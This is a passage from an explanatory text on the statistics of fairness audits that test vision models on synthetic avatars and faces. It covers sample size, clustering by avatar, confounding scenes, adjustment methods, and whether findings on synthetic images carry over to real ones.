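With a margin of 5 points, the 480-clip example could not pass even if the subgroups' measured scores were identical, because the 90% interval extends about 8.5 points either side of the measured difference. If two subgroups both had a true accuracy of 80%, the team would need about 1,100 clips in each for an 80% chance of passing. The team could claim that all four subgroups are equivalent only if every pair passed, which would take even more clips.

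The margin depends on how much harm a difference would do, so statistics can't determine it. The team has to set it before seeing the data. The 90% interval in the example ends just below 17 points, so someone who chose the margin afterward could declare the subgroups equivalent "within 17 points".

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of starting assumption as a moral question about who bears the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes a model is fair until there is evidence that it isn't, and their "pessimist" presumes the opposite. They also replace equality with a minimum standard, under which a model is fair if it works well enough for every group.

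For each group, the optimist adds 1.64 standard errors to the accuracy and the pessimist subtracts 1.64. Each then takes the lowest result over all groups. In the example, both lowest results come from darker-skinned women. The optimist would accept the model as fair for any required accuracy up to 82%, while the pessimist would accept it only up to 69%. If the requirement were 75%, the optimist would accept the model and the pessimist would reject it, using the same 480 clips.

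The optimist's rule is risky when groups are small. A model that got five out of ten questions right for some group would have an upper limit of 76% and would meet a 75% requirement. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could reward people for not collecting data. They looked for this effect in benchmark datasets and found that the optimist's figure generally rose with more data. But they gave the models more training data, which can improve the models. Testing a finished model on extra clips does not improve it, so in an audit the rule could still reward collecting less data.

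### Counting avatars instead of clips

The calculations so far assume that each of a subgroup's 120 clips is a separate piece of evidence. But the clips show only two avatars, and anything odd about one avatar may affect all 60 of its clips.

Suppose the results for the avatars in the highest- and lowest-scoring subgroups were:

| Avatar | Correct out of 60 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned woman W1 | 40 | 66.7% |
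| Darker-skinned woman W2 | 51 | 85.0% |
| Lighter-skinned man M1 | 46 | 76.7% |
| Lighter-skinned man M2 | 55 | 91.7% |

These add up to the same 91 and 101 correct answers as before. But the two women differ by 18 points and the two men by 15, both much more than the 8.3 points between the subgroups. If the team had built only W2 and M1, it would have found the same 8.3-point gap, but in favour of the darker-skinned woman.

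Survey statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of clips per avatar, and r is the correlation between results for two clips of the same avatar. r is also the share of the total variation that comes from differences between avatars in the same subgroup. Dividing the total number of clips by the design effect gives the number of independent clips that would carry the same information.

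With m = 60 clips per avatar and a correlation of r = 0.05 between clips of the same avatar, the design effect is 3.95, so 120 clips provide about as much information as 30 independent clips. At 80% accuracy, even this small correlation means that the true accuracies of avatars within a subgroup have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Under this assumption, the standard error of each subgroup score rises from 3.7 to 7.3 points, and four equal subgroups would show an average gap of about 15 points. The smallest detectable gap between two subgroups doubles to about 29 points. A test that doesn't account for the clustering would find a significant difference between two equal subgroups about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

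Making more clips with the same avatars raises that false alarm rate. With 600 clips per avatar, it would be about 72%, because the extra clips measure the differences between these particular avatars more precisely. If clips of the same avatar have a correlation of 0.05, two avatars can never provide more information than 40 independent clips, however many clips the team makes.

Building more avatars does help. The next table shows what the team would need in each subgroup to tell 80% from 75%, again with r = 0.05:

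| Clips per avatar | Avatars per subgroup | Clips per subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 72 | 4,320 |
| 600 | 57 | 34,200 |

The right value of r depends on the model and the avatars, and clustering in ordinary language-model tests shows how much it can vary. Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, they were 1.88 times as large. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can now do these calculations from a table of individual results. An auditor must still specify which clips belong together, and no formula works well with only two avatars per subgroup.

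Asking the model the same question several times helps even less than making new clips. Miller recommends averaging the repeated answers to reduce randomness, but warns against counting each answer as a separate observation. With five answers to each of 480 clips, the sample is still 480 clips and eight avatars.

### How few avatars limit any test

A shuffling test that uses the table's four avatars as its units can't give a two-sided p-value below 1/3. There are six ways to label two of them as women and the other two as men. Even if both men had scored higher than both women, two of the six arrangements would give a gap that large, one in each direction. With the actual scores, four of the six give a difference of at least 8.3 points, so p is 0.67.

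An ordinary t-test on the four avatar scores can give smaller p-values, but only by assuming that avatar scores follow a bell curve, and four scores are too few to confirm that. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.55 and a 95% interval for the difference from −43 to +59 points.

When the shuffling test compares two subgroups of three avatars each, the number in each combination of race and gender in the VALID library, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four avatars in each subgroup, it is 2/70, or about 0.03. The team in the example could get a p-value that low if it ignored gender and compared its four darker-skinned avatars with its four lighter-skinned ones. If it shuffled skin tone separately among the women and the men, to keep gender balanced, there would be 36 possible arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value would be 2/36, or 0.056.

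A team needs fewer base figures if it renders each one with both darker and lighter skin. It can then test the gap by shuffling the two labels within each pair. Six base figures give 64 possible arrangements, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. This tests the effect of the edit, which may change more than skin tone.

### An old problem in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this for more than 60 years, because their experiments often use a few words, faces or actors to represent a whole category. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The fallacy is to test only whether a result would hold for new participants, then claim that it would also hold for new words.

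Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate this fallacy with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. The first is about a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second is about a region that responds more to nouns than to verbs. The data may support only the first, but researchers nearly always want to publish the second. In a random sample of 100 brain-imaging experiments, 63 used several stimuli in a way that called for generalising to others. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several datasets with a model that allowed for differences between stimuli, and found that most of the original test statistics were 50% to 200% too large.

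The false alarm rates in the avatar example are not unusual. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that standard tests could produce at least ten times as many false alarms as intended. Adding participants raises the false alarm rate further, just as adding clips does in an audit. The rate can then approach 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019).

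Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that if an experiment uses one man and one woman as stimuli to represent their genders, the effective sample size is one, however many participants take part. The test in which GPT-4o rated 4,000 lecture excerpts next to pictures of four teachers has this design.

In one of their examples, studies had disagreed about whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults, and most had filmed only one child and one adult reading the same testimony. A later study filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had therefore depended mostly on which child and which adult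 were filmed.

Wells and Windschitl also describe an error that ordinary statistics courses leave out, in which a study finds a significant difference in the opposite direction from the real one. They calculate an 11% chance of this error when a researcher picks one person from each of two groups whose scores overlap by half, and a chance of nearly 23% when the overlap is 71%. Larger samples of participants make the wrong result more convincing.

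Researchers often miss the problem even when looking for flaws. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists and students a description of a study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions. Fewer than 15% of academic staff pointed out that the study needed more than one man and one woman. When the description named the two Frank and Judy, 63% did. Audits could likewise refer to avatars individually. "The model did worse on W1 and W2 than on M1 and M2" describes the example accurately, and few readers would take it as a finding about darker-skinned women in general.

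Testing more models on the same avatars doesn't solve the problem either. If five models all score lower on avatar W1, its badly rendered mouth may be the cause of all five low scores.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose stimuli to make sure that an effect has the suspected cause, rather than rely on a large random sample. In this view, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can often be enough, and the most useful analysis is a plot of the result for each one, because an average can hide large differences.

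One example is a study of whether people prefer partners who adopt an expansive pose. On average, participants chose Black partners almost equally often in both poses (22% and 23% of the time), and the original authors concluded that the pose made no difference. But participants chose one Black partner 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an expansive one. Pose had a significant effect for about half of the partners individually, but these effects cancelled out in the average.

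Whether a few avatars are enough therefore depends on the claim. A team that wants to know whether a loose sleeve hides the object in a person's hand can learn a lot from five avatars. A claim about darker-skinned women in general covers thousands of faces that the team never rendered, and the team can't learn how much those would vary by choosing its avatars carefully. Plotting every avatar's score is useful in both cases and takes little work. In the example, the plot would show W1 far below the rest.

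### Using the matched scenes

Comparing two avatars is more precise when both appear in the same scenes, because some scenes are hard whoever appears in them. Miller recommends analysing differences question by question when two models answer the same questions. The same method works scene by scene for one model and two avatars. Subtracting one avatar's result from the other's in each scene removes more noise when the two sets of results are more strongly correlated.

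When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard paired test is McNemar's test. Suppose W1 and M1 appear in the same 60 scenes with these results:

| | M1 right | M1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **W1 right** | 37 | 3 |
| **W1 wrong** | 9 | 11 |

The model was right for M1 in 46 of the 60 scenes and for W1 in 40, a gap of 10 points. The test ignores the 48 scenes where it was right for both or wrong for both, because they don't show which avatar it handles better. In the other 12, it was right only for M1 in 9 and only for W1 in 3. If the avatar made no difference, each of these 12 scenes would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be 598/4,096, or about 0.15. For a 10 to 2 split, it would be about 0.04.

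Pairing reduces the standard error of this gap from 8.2 to 5.6 points, about the same reduction as filming twice as many scenes. But the test still concerns only W1 and M1. If the team filmed 600 scenes and found a split of 90 to 30, the p-value would be far below 0.001. That would be strong evidence that the model handles M1 better than W1, but it would not show whether another pair would have the same gap.

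A mixed model can use all 480 clips and allow for both scenes and avatars. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, proposed such models for experiments in which many participants respond to the same stimuli, such as photographs of Black and White people. For the audit, the model would be

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + skin tone + gender + (skin tone × gender) + scene + avatar

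Log-odds express a probability on a scale where effects can be added without the probability going below 0% or above 100%. The skin-tone and gender terms, including their combination, are "fixed effects", the differences the team wants to estimate. The scene and avatar terms are "random effects", which means the model treats the 60 scenes and eight avatars as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The uncertainty about skin tone then includes the possibility that other avatars would have given different results.

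If skin tone might have a larger effect in some scenes, such as dim ones, the team can add a random effect for that too. The model can't correct for a design in which the subgroups appeared in different scenes that also varied in difficulty for other reasons.

Eight avatars are very few for this method, because after the model estimates four subgroup averages, only four independent comparisons remain to show how much avatars vary. The estimate of that variation may even be zero by chance. The model then treats the clips of each avatar as unrelated and gives much the same overconfident answer as before. The team should check for a zero estimate and compare the result with a shuffling test on the avatar scores.

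A better design would keep the total at 480 clips but use more avatars. The team could build 12 avatars per subgroup and place each in ten of the 60 scenes, so that every scene appears twice in every subgroup. With r = 0.05, the design effect falls from 3.95 to 1.45, and the 120 clips in each subgroup provide as much information as about 83 independent clips, instead of 30. The 12 avatars have to be distinct from one another, which isn't guaranteed with generated faces, as the near-duplicates in *SynPAIN* show. Building 48 avatars also costs more than building eight, but no number of extra scenes with the original eight would achieve the same gain.

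## When the scenes differ along with the people

In the 480-clip example, the model scored 8.3 points higher on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Chance or one odd avatar could explain this gap. If the team filmed different scenes for each avatar, the scenes could explain it too.

Suppose that some scenes are easy and others, with poor light or a partly hidden object, are hard. The model answers 90% of questions correctly in easy scenes and 60% in hard ones, whoever appears. By accident, darker-skinned women end up in more of the hard scenes than anyone else:

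| Subgroup | Easy scenes | Hard scenes | Expected correct | Actual correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 64 | 56 | 91.2 | 91 |
| Darker-skinned men | 77 | 43 | 95.1 | 95 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 83 | 37 | 96.9 | 97 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 96 | 24 | 100.8 | 101 |

The expected numbers round to the actual ones, so a model that treats everyone identically could have produced all four scores. With two kinds of scene, the mix creates a gap of

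(easy score − hard score) × difference in the share of easy scenes

Here that is 30 points × (80% − 53.3%), or 8 points. The other 0.3 comes from rounding to whole clips.

Scene difficulty is a confounder in this example because it differs between subgroups and affects the score. Dim light would not create a gap if every subgroup had the same number of dim scenes, nor would a blue wall behind only one subgroup if its colour had no effect on the answers.

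The team can check this explanation by calculating what each subgroup would score on the same mix of scenes. Two thirds of the 480 scenes are easy, and on that mix every subgroup scores 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 60 = 80%, so the gap disappears.

### How scenes can hide a gap

The scene mix can also make unequal treatment look equal. Suppose a model is 85% accurate in easy scenes and 55% accurate in hard ones for group A, but 90% and 60% accurate for group B. Group A has 90 easy scenes and 30 hard ones, while group B has 70 and 50:

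- Group A: 0.85 × 90 + 0.55 × 30 = 93 correct
- Group B: 0.90 × 70 + 0.60 × 50 = 93 correct

Both groups score 77.5%, although the model is 5 points less accurate for group A in each kind of scene. If two thirds of each group's scenes were easy, group A would score 75% and the other group 80%.

Differences between scenes may also hide demographic differences in photographs of real people. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly CLIP associates faces with words such as "friendly". With the matched synthetic faces that Liang and colleagues had made, the six combinations of race and gender formed clearly separate clusters. In two collections of real photographs, the same groups overlapped so much that the differences were no longer apparent.

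Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled variation in the photographs hid the differences. On the synthetic faces, smiling changed CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic groups were more uniform than real ones, because the editing software moved every face in the same direction to change its race. The study also tested only one version of CLIP.

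### Four ways to adjust

Filming matched scenes prevents the problem, but a team that already has unmatched clips can still match, stratify, reweight or fit a regression. All four methods need a record of what each scene was like, and the team has to make that record without looking at the model's answers. If the team called a scene "hard" whenever the model got the question wrong, every subgroup would score 0% on hard scenes and 100% on easy ones, and any gap between subgroups would disappear.

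Matching after the fact pairs each clip from one subgroup with a similar clip from another and drops the rest:

adjusted gap = average over pairs of (result for A − result for B)

Darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men share 64 easy scenes and 24 hard ones. On those 88 pairs, the score would be 81.8% for both subgroups, but the team would have to discard 32 clips from each. The method assumes that paired clips are equally difficult.

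*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) matches real photographs of women and men by hair. It drops images of bald people, then pairs each woman's image with the man's image whose hair covers the most similar area. It keeps a pair only if the area covered by hair in both images is more than 80% of the area covered by hair in at least one.

Stratifying means comparing subgroups separately within each kind of scene:

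gap in scenes of kind s = score(A, s) − score(B, s)

This shows whether the gap is larger in some scenes than in others, but each comparison has fewer clips. The score for lighter-skinned men in hard scenes would come from only 24 clips and have a standard error of 10 points.

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* to investigate contradictory results. Their dataset contains 10,318 photographs of consenting people from 81 countries and areas. Person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on these photographs, but more accurate for lighter skin on an older dataset, FACET. One detector's accuracy depended on how many body points, such as elbows and knees, were visible. Among images with many visible points, there was no significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that hidden body parts explain much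 of the disparity, though a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of images.

Stratifying can also show that a suspected confounder explains very little. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared body poses instead of demographic groups, using 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. At one confidence setting, eight detectors missed people standing with straight legs close together 6.8 points more often, on average, than people with bent or open legs. The standing people might have been missed more often because they were further away and looked smaller in the image. The researchers therefore repeated the test on people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap kept its direction, and the average gaps between poses changed by at most about 1.4 points.

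That makes size an unlikely explanation, but the gap could partly reflect people standing behind parked cars, since hidden ankles raised the miss rate by more than 22 points.

Reweighting calculates each subgroup's score on a common mix of scenes, as in the 80% calculation above:

adjusted score(g) = Σ common share(s) × score(g, s)

This is the same as weighting each clip by the common share of its kind of scene divided by that kind's share in the clip's subgroup. An easy clip of a darker-skinned woman would count as 1.25 clips and a hard one as 0.71. For lighter-skinned men, an easy clip would count as 0.83 and a hard one as 1.67.

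If the gap varies between kinds of scene, the result depends on the mix of scenes the team chooses. Hausladen and colleagues found an extreme case in which CLIP associated Black women with competence less than any other group when they were frowning, and more than any other group when they were smiling the most. An auditor could make Black women rank high or low by choosing the mix of expressions, so a single adjusted score would be misleading.

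Figures from Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, make it possible to try reweighting on a real audit. They tested IBM's gender classifier on a close copy of the Gender Shades portraits and sorted the women by hair length:

| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
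| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

These figures imply overall accuracies of about 80% and 95%, a gap of 15 points. If darker-skinned women had short hair only as often as lighter-skinned women, their accuracy would be about 84% and the gap would be 11 points. The difference in hair length therefore accounts for about 4 of the 15 points. This estimate is rough, because Muthukumar and colleagues report overall accuracies of 82.5% and 98.5%, which don't quite fit the table.

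Regression estimates the effects of the scene and the subgroup together. In its simplest form,

accuracy = baseline + scene effect + subgroup effect

For the 480 clips, the regression gives a baseline of 60%, a 30-point gain for an easy scene, and an effect of zero for every subgroup. In the example with 93 correct answers for each group, belonging to group B adds 5 points. Regression can handle many confounders at once, but this version assumes that a hard scene lowers every subgroup's accuracy by the same number of points.

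### When a subgroup never appears in some scenes

Suppose the lighter-skinned men appear only in easy scenes, where the model scores 90% on them. On a mix that is two thirds easy, its score on them could be anywhere from 60% to 93%, because it was never tested on them in hard scenes. Reweighting fails because it would have to divide by zero. Having very few hard scenes is almost as bad. If only one of the men's 120 clips were hard, it would have to count as 40 clips, and the model's answer on that clip would move the score by 33 points.

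Regression would still produce an estimate, since it assumes that hard scenes would lower the men's scores by the same 30 points as everyone else's. The team can't test that assumption with this data, and the software may not warn them that the estimate depends on it.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, avoid extreme weights by adjusting in the other direction. They compare a subgroup's score with what the whole population would score on that subgroup's mix:

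expected score(g) = Σ g's share(s) × everyone's score(s)

For darker-skinned women, the expected score is 0.533 × 90 + 0.467 × 60 = 76%. Their actual score is also 76% before rounding to whole clips, so the mix of scenes fully accounts for it.

But this method can give false reassurance. If darker-skinned women were the only people in hard scenes, "everyone's score" there would be their own score, so the comparison would show no difference in those scenes, however badly the model did. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that if the inputs almost completely reveal someone's subgroup, adjusting for those inputs can appear to explain any gap.

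The team can either film the missing combinations or limit its conclusion to scenes that all subgroups share. Filming the missing combinations is easy with avatars, but an auditor can't create people who are missing from a set of real portraits. For example, the Gender Shades portraits of members of parliament include few long-haired men.

### Varying skin tone, hair length and gender separately

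In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used generated faces to fill in these combinations. Liang and colleagues later extended their method to face recognition.

The researchers first had people label 5,000 random faces from a GAN and used the labels to find an editing direction for each attribute. At first, shortening a face's hair also made the face look more masculine, so they adjusted each direction to be at right angles to the others. They then made 1,000 grids of eight faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

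Five annotators rated every face on each of eight scales, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake it looked. Their perceptions served as the ground truth, so a face edited to look like a woman was labeled a man if they saw a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed children and teenagers, because parliaments contain only adults, leaving 5,335.

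They tested two gender classifiers they had trained themselves, one on photographs of celebrities and one on a more balanced collection. Both were research models with a standard design of the time, and the results may not apply to current models. On a copy of the Gender Shades portraits, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had.

On the synthetic faces, by contrast, both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Skin tone made no consistent difference.

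To separate the effects further, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a regression to the errors:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if a face has a certain characteristic, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the change in the log-odds of an error when that characteristic is present and the others stay the same. Gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

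The researchers' explanation is that darker-skinned women in the portraits tended to have shorter hair, so a bias related to hair looked like one related to skin. To fix the classifier, a developer relying on the portraits might add more darker-skinned women to the training data, while one relying on the synthetic faces might add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

An earlier experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues supports the finding on skin tone. They lightened the skin in photographs of 212 darker-skinned women and ran the edited photographs through IBM's classifier. Lightening changed the classification from wrong to right for only 5 or 9 of the women, depending on the method.

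The synthetic faces still contained confounders. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes also gave him a beard, which may be why long hair didn't cause more errors on men. The regression could account for beards, because the annotators had rated them, but not for earrings, which nobody had rated. The editor tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, which could have hidden an effect of skin tone.

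Discarding ambiguous faces could have had the same effect if annotators found more of the darker-skinned women ambiguous. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hair matters but weaker evidence that skin tone doesn't.

The result is also limited to skin tone, which is only one part of apparent race. When Liang and colleagues changed the apparent race of whole faces, they found racial gaps in face recognition even under matched conditions. Controlling for other factors can remove a gap, but doesn't always.

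### Adjusting for too much

Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions for reading a regression coefficient as the effect of an attribute. The equation must fit the data reasonably well, include every relevant confounder, and leave out anything the attribute itself affects. Auditors can easily break the last condition by adding every variable they have.

Suppose the team films all eight avatars in the same 60 scenes with the same lights. The camera underexposes darker faces more often, and the model is 90% accurate when a face is well exposed and 60% accurate when it isn't. Darker-skinned women are well exposed in 64 of their 120 clips and lighter-skinned men in 96 of theirs. These are the same numbers as in the first table of this section, so adjusting for exposure would again reduce the accuracy gap to zero.

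This time the adjustment would be a mistake. Skin tone caused the poor exposure, which caused the wrong answers, so the gap is a real effect of skin tone. The adjustment would only show how that effect comes about. No statistical test on these counts can distinguish the two situations, so the team has to know how it made the clips.

A useful rule is to adjust for anything the team fixed before it chose the avatar, such as the room, the lights and the question. Anything that could change when the avatar changes, such as exposure or how much of the face is visible, needs a separate analysis.

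### Is hair a confounder?

Hair only partly fits this rule. An editor can change it without changing skin tone or gender, but hairstyles differ between groups because of culture, fashion and hair texture.

Researchers also disagree about how much hair length matters. Muthukumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, concluded that it was not behind the errors on darker-skinned women. They trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, and the gap remained. One classifier was right for 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women. Because these were new classifiers, the test shows that a gap can arise without hair but doesn't measure how much hair contributed to the errors of IBM's product. The reweighted figures above suggest it contributed something.

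The answer also depends on what counts as short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues classified 46% of the lighter-skinned women as having short hair, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost none in a very similar set of portraits. Adjusting for "short" and "long" hair also doesn't remove any differences within those two broad categories.

*Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) reports that women's hairstyles cover more of the face on average, and that women's faces differ less from one another than men's do. It argues that these differences explain why face recognition is less accurate for women. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) adds makeup as a cause. Xiang and colleagues also traced lower accuracy for people who use "she/her" pronouns to their more varied hairstyles. They suggest making models more robust to changes of hairstyle, which wouldn't require collecting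 more photographs of particular groups.

These findings help locate what causes the errors, but they don't show that the errors are harmless. If a system fails to recognise a woman because of her hairstyle, she still has to deal with the consequences. Calling hair the "real" cause can make the problem sound like her choice, when the developer could have trained the system on more hairstyles.

Much of the dispute comes from using one number to answer two questions. An engineer may want to know whether changing skin tone alone would change the output. Hair is a confounder for that question, so the audit should hold it constant. A regulator may instead want to know which people experience the most errors, and removing the effect of hair would then understate the harm, because hair is part of how people in each group look.

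Pedestrian detection has a similar problem with children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. If small size is the reason, adjusting for height would remove the gap and show engineers what to improve, but it would not make the car safer for children.

The team can use an unadjusted gap to answer the regulator's question only if the test resembles real use. The maker of a synthetic dataset decides how often each hairstyle and scene appears, so the team needs outside data on how often they occur for each group in real use. Suppose that in real use, 30% of darker-skinned women's clips and 20% of lighter-skinned men's clips are hard. The model that is 90% accurate in easy scenes and 60% accurate in hard ones would then be 81% accurate for the women and 84% accurate for the men. The same model's gap is 8 points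 on the original clips, zero on a common mix and 3 points in real use.

### Why equal scores can be the wrong target

Auditors who check only for equal scores assume that a fair model would produce them. Pfohl and colleagues show that this assumption is often false, even with unlimited data and the best possible model. Some inputs contain too little information for anyone to answer reliably. If those inputs are more common in one subgroup, its score will be lower.

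Suppose no model can score above 90% in easy scenes or 60% in hard ones. On the original mix of scenes, the best possible scores are then 76% for darker-skinned women and 84% for lighter-skinned men. A model that scored 76% for both groups would pass a test of equality, but it would be less accurate than it could be for the men and no more accurate for the women.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which adjustment, if any, should remove a gap. If subgroups differ only in how often each kind of input occurs, adjusting for the inputs is enough, provided the model doesn't use subgroup membership to make its predictions. If they differ only in how often each answer is correct, adjusting for the correct answer is enough, on the same condition. If the same input is more likely to have a certain answer in one subgroup than in another, neither adjustment will generally remove the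 gap.

In a video test, it is easy to miss that the mix of correct answers differs between groups. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when the correct answer is "standing" and 55% of the time otherwise. If "standing" is correct in 90 of group A's 120 clips and 60 of group B's 120, the model scores 85% on group A and 75% on group B. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of correct answers, and a table of lighting conditions would not reveal it.

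A vision-language model may use the apparent race or gender of the person in the image even when the question has nothing to do with either. A gap that remains after adjusting for the scene could be a sign of this, if the team recorded the scenes well enough.

A model can have an adjusted gap of zero and still not be good enough. The gap doesn't show whether some scenes are hard for any model or whether this model handles them badly because its training data contained too few of them. In the second case, people who are often in dim rooms get worse service for a reason the developer could fix. Having humans answer the same questions would help tell these cases apart. If they get 95% right in the hard scenes and the model gets 60%, the model is weak on those scenes.

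Pfohl and colleagues also tried their method on census data from California. Adjusting for inputs such as age and education explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for models predicting income than for models predicting enrolment in public health insurance. They recommend reporting adjusted results next to ordinary subgroup scores, and using knowledge of how the data came about to choose what to adjust for. For the 480 clips, that means publishing the lighting, camera position, question and correct answer for every clip, so that readers who disagree with the team's adjustment can make their own.

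## Whether results on synthetic people hold for real ones

Suppose the team in the invented example builds more avatars, films them in matched scenes and still finds that the model does worse on darker-skinned women. The team has then learned how the model handles rendered figures, but it can't learn from more avatars whether the model would also do worse on real darker-skinned women.

### How synthetic people create or hide a gap

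A generator tends to produce its best images of whatever was most common in its training data. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, trained one on about 500,000 close-up images of skin lesions. They compared its output with real images using FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ (lower is better). FID was 25.7 for the age group around 60, which supplied 12.5% of the training images, and 40.6 for the group around 10, which supplied 0.35%. FID also tends to be higher when there are few real images, so the true difference in quality may be smaller. But if one group's synthetic images are less faithful, a classifier may do worse on them than it would on photographs, which creates a performance gap between groups.

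Synthetic faces are also less varied in some groups. *SynthFaces* sampled about 28,000 identities and found that near-duplicates clustered in race and age groups that were rare in the training data. Filtering out near-duplicates and faulty images left 15,000 identities but made the age balance worse. The paper also tested Flux.2, an ordinary image generator, by measuring the average distance from a face to its nearest neighbour, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.257 with a generic prompt and 0.201 when each demographic group was requested in turn. The paper's own method reached 0.751. These distances come from a face recognition model, which may be worse at telling people apart in some groups.

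In face recognition, synthetic faces that look alike within one group cause extra false matches, which creates a gap in error rates between groups. In other tasks, low variety is more likely to hide a gap, because unusual faces often cause the errors and a generator that produces mostly typical faces leaves them out.

Face recognition tests are also less reliable when a dataset's identities are poorly separated. *Beyond Real Faces*, a 2025 survey of 25 synthetic face datasets, measured this separation with a recognition model trained on real faces. In ControlFace10k, a dataset meant for testing such systems, two pictures of the same person had an average similarity of 0.667, and pictures of different people 0.624. With the match threshold set to give both kinds of pair the same error rate, that rate was 40.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh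 and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite fault, in which pictures filed under one identity differ in apparent gender or race. Either fault creates an apparent accuracy gap between groups if it is more common in one of them, and hides a real gap if it is severe in all of them, because errors in the dataset then outnumber the model's own. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge every pair.

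A skin-type label that barely changes the picture also hides differences in how well a classifier performs across skin types. Watanabe and colleagues' synthetic images didn't get progressively darker from skin type I to type VI. The real images didn't either, partly because lighting and cameras varied. But if the words "type VI" don't affect a generator's output, the images won't show the labeled difference, and the classifier's scores for different skin types will converge.

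Rendering artefacts, such as waxy skin or misshapen teeth, create a gap in scores between groups when they are worse for one group. If they are equally bad for everyone, they can push all the scores so low that the groups can differ only slightly.

Finally, synthetic scenes may lack the clutter, blur and bad light that cause errors in real use, so an audit that relies on them can miss gaps between groups. Suppose a model is 98% accurate for both groups in clean scenes, but 85% accurate for group A and 70% for group B in messy ones. An audit with only clean scenes finds no gap, but if a third of real scenes are messy, the gap in use is 5 points. In an extreme case of an easy synthetic test, a model trained on SynFace, an early dataset in the survey, was 99.98% accurate on a synthetic benchmark from the same study. In a later reproduction, a model trained on SynFace was only about 86% accurate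 on the real benchmark that the synthetic one imitated.

### What it means for results to agree

Auditors use synthetic data to choose between models, to find the subgroup that a model serves worst, or to measure how large a gap is. Each use needs a different kind of agreement with real data:

- Model ranking: the models come in the same order on synthetic and real people.
- Subgroup ranking: for a given model, the subgroups come in the same order.
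- Gap size: the difference between the same two subgroups is about as large.

Subgroups can rank in the same order on synthetic and real images even when the gaps between their scores differ greatly. If three subgroups score 80%, 81% and 82% on synthetic images and 60%, 75% and 90% on real ones, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2 points on synthetic images and 30 on real ones. That gap can also be the same size on both while a different subgroup scores lowest on each.

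### Three classifiers on real and synthetic skin lesions

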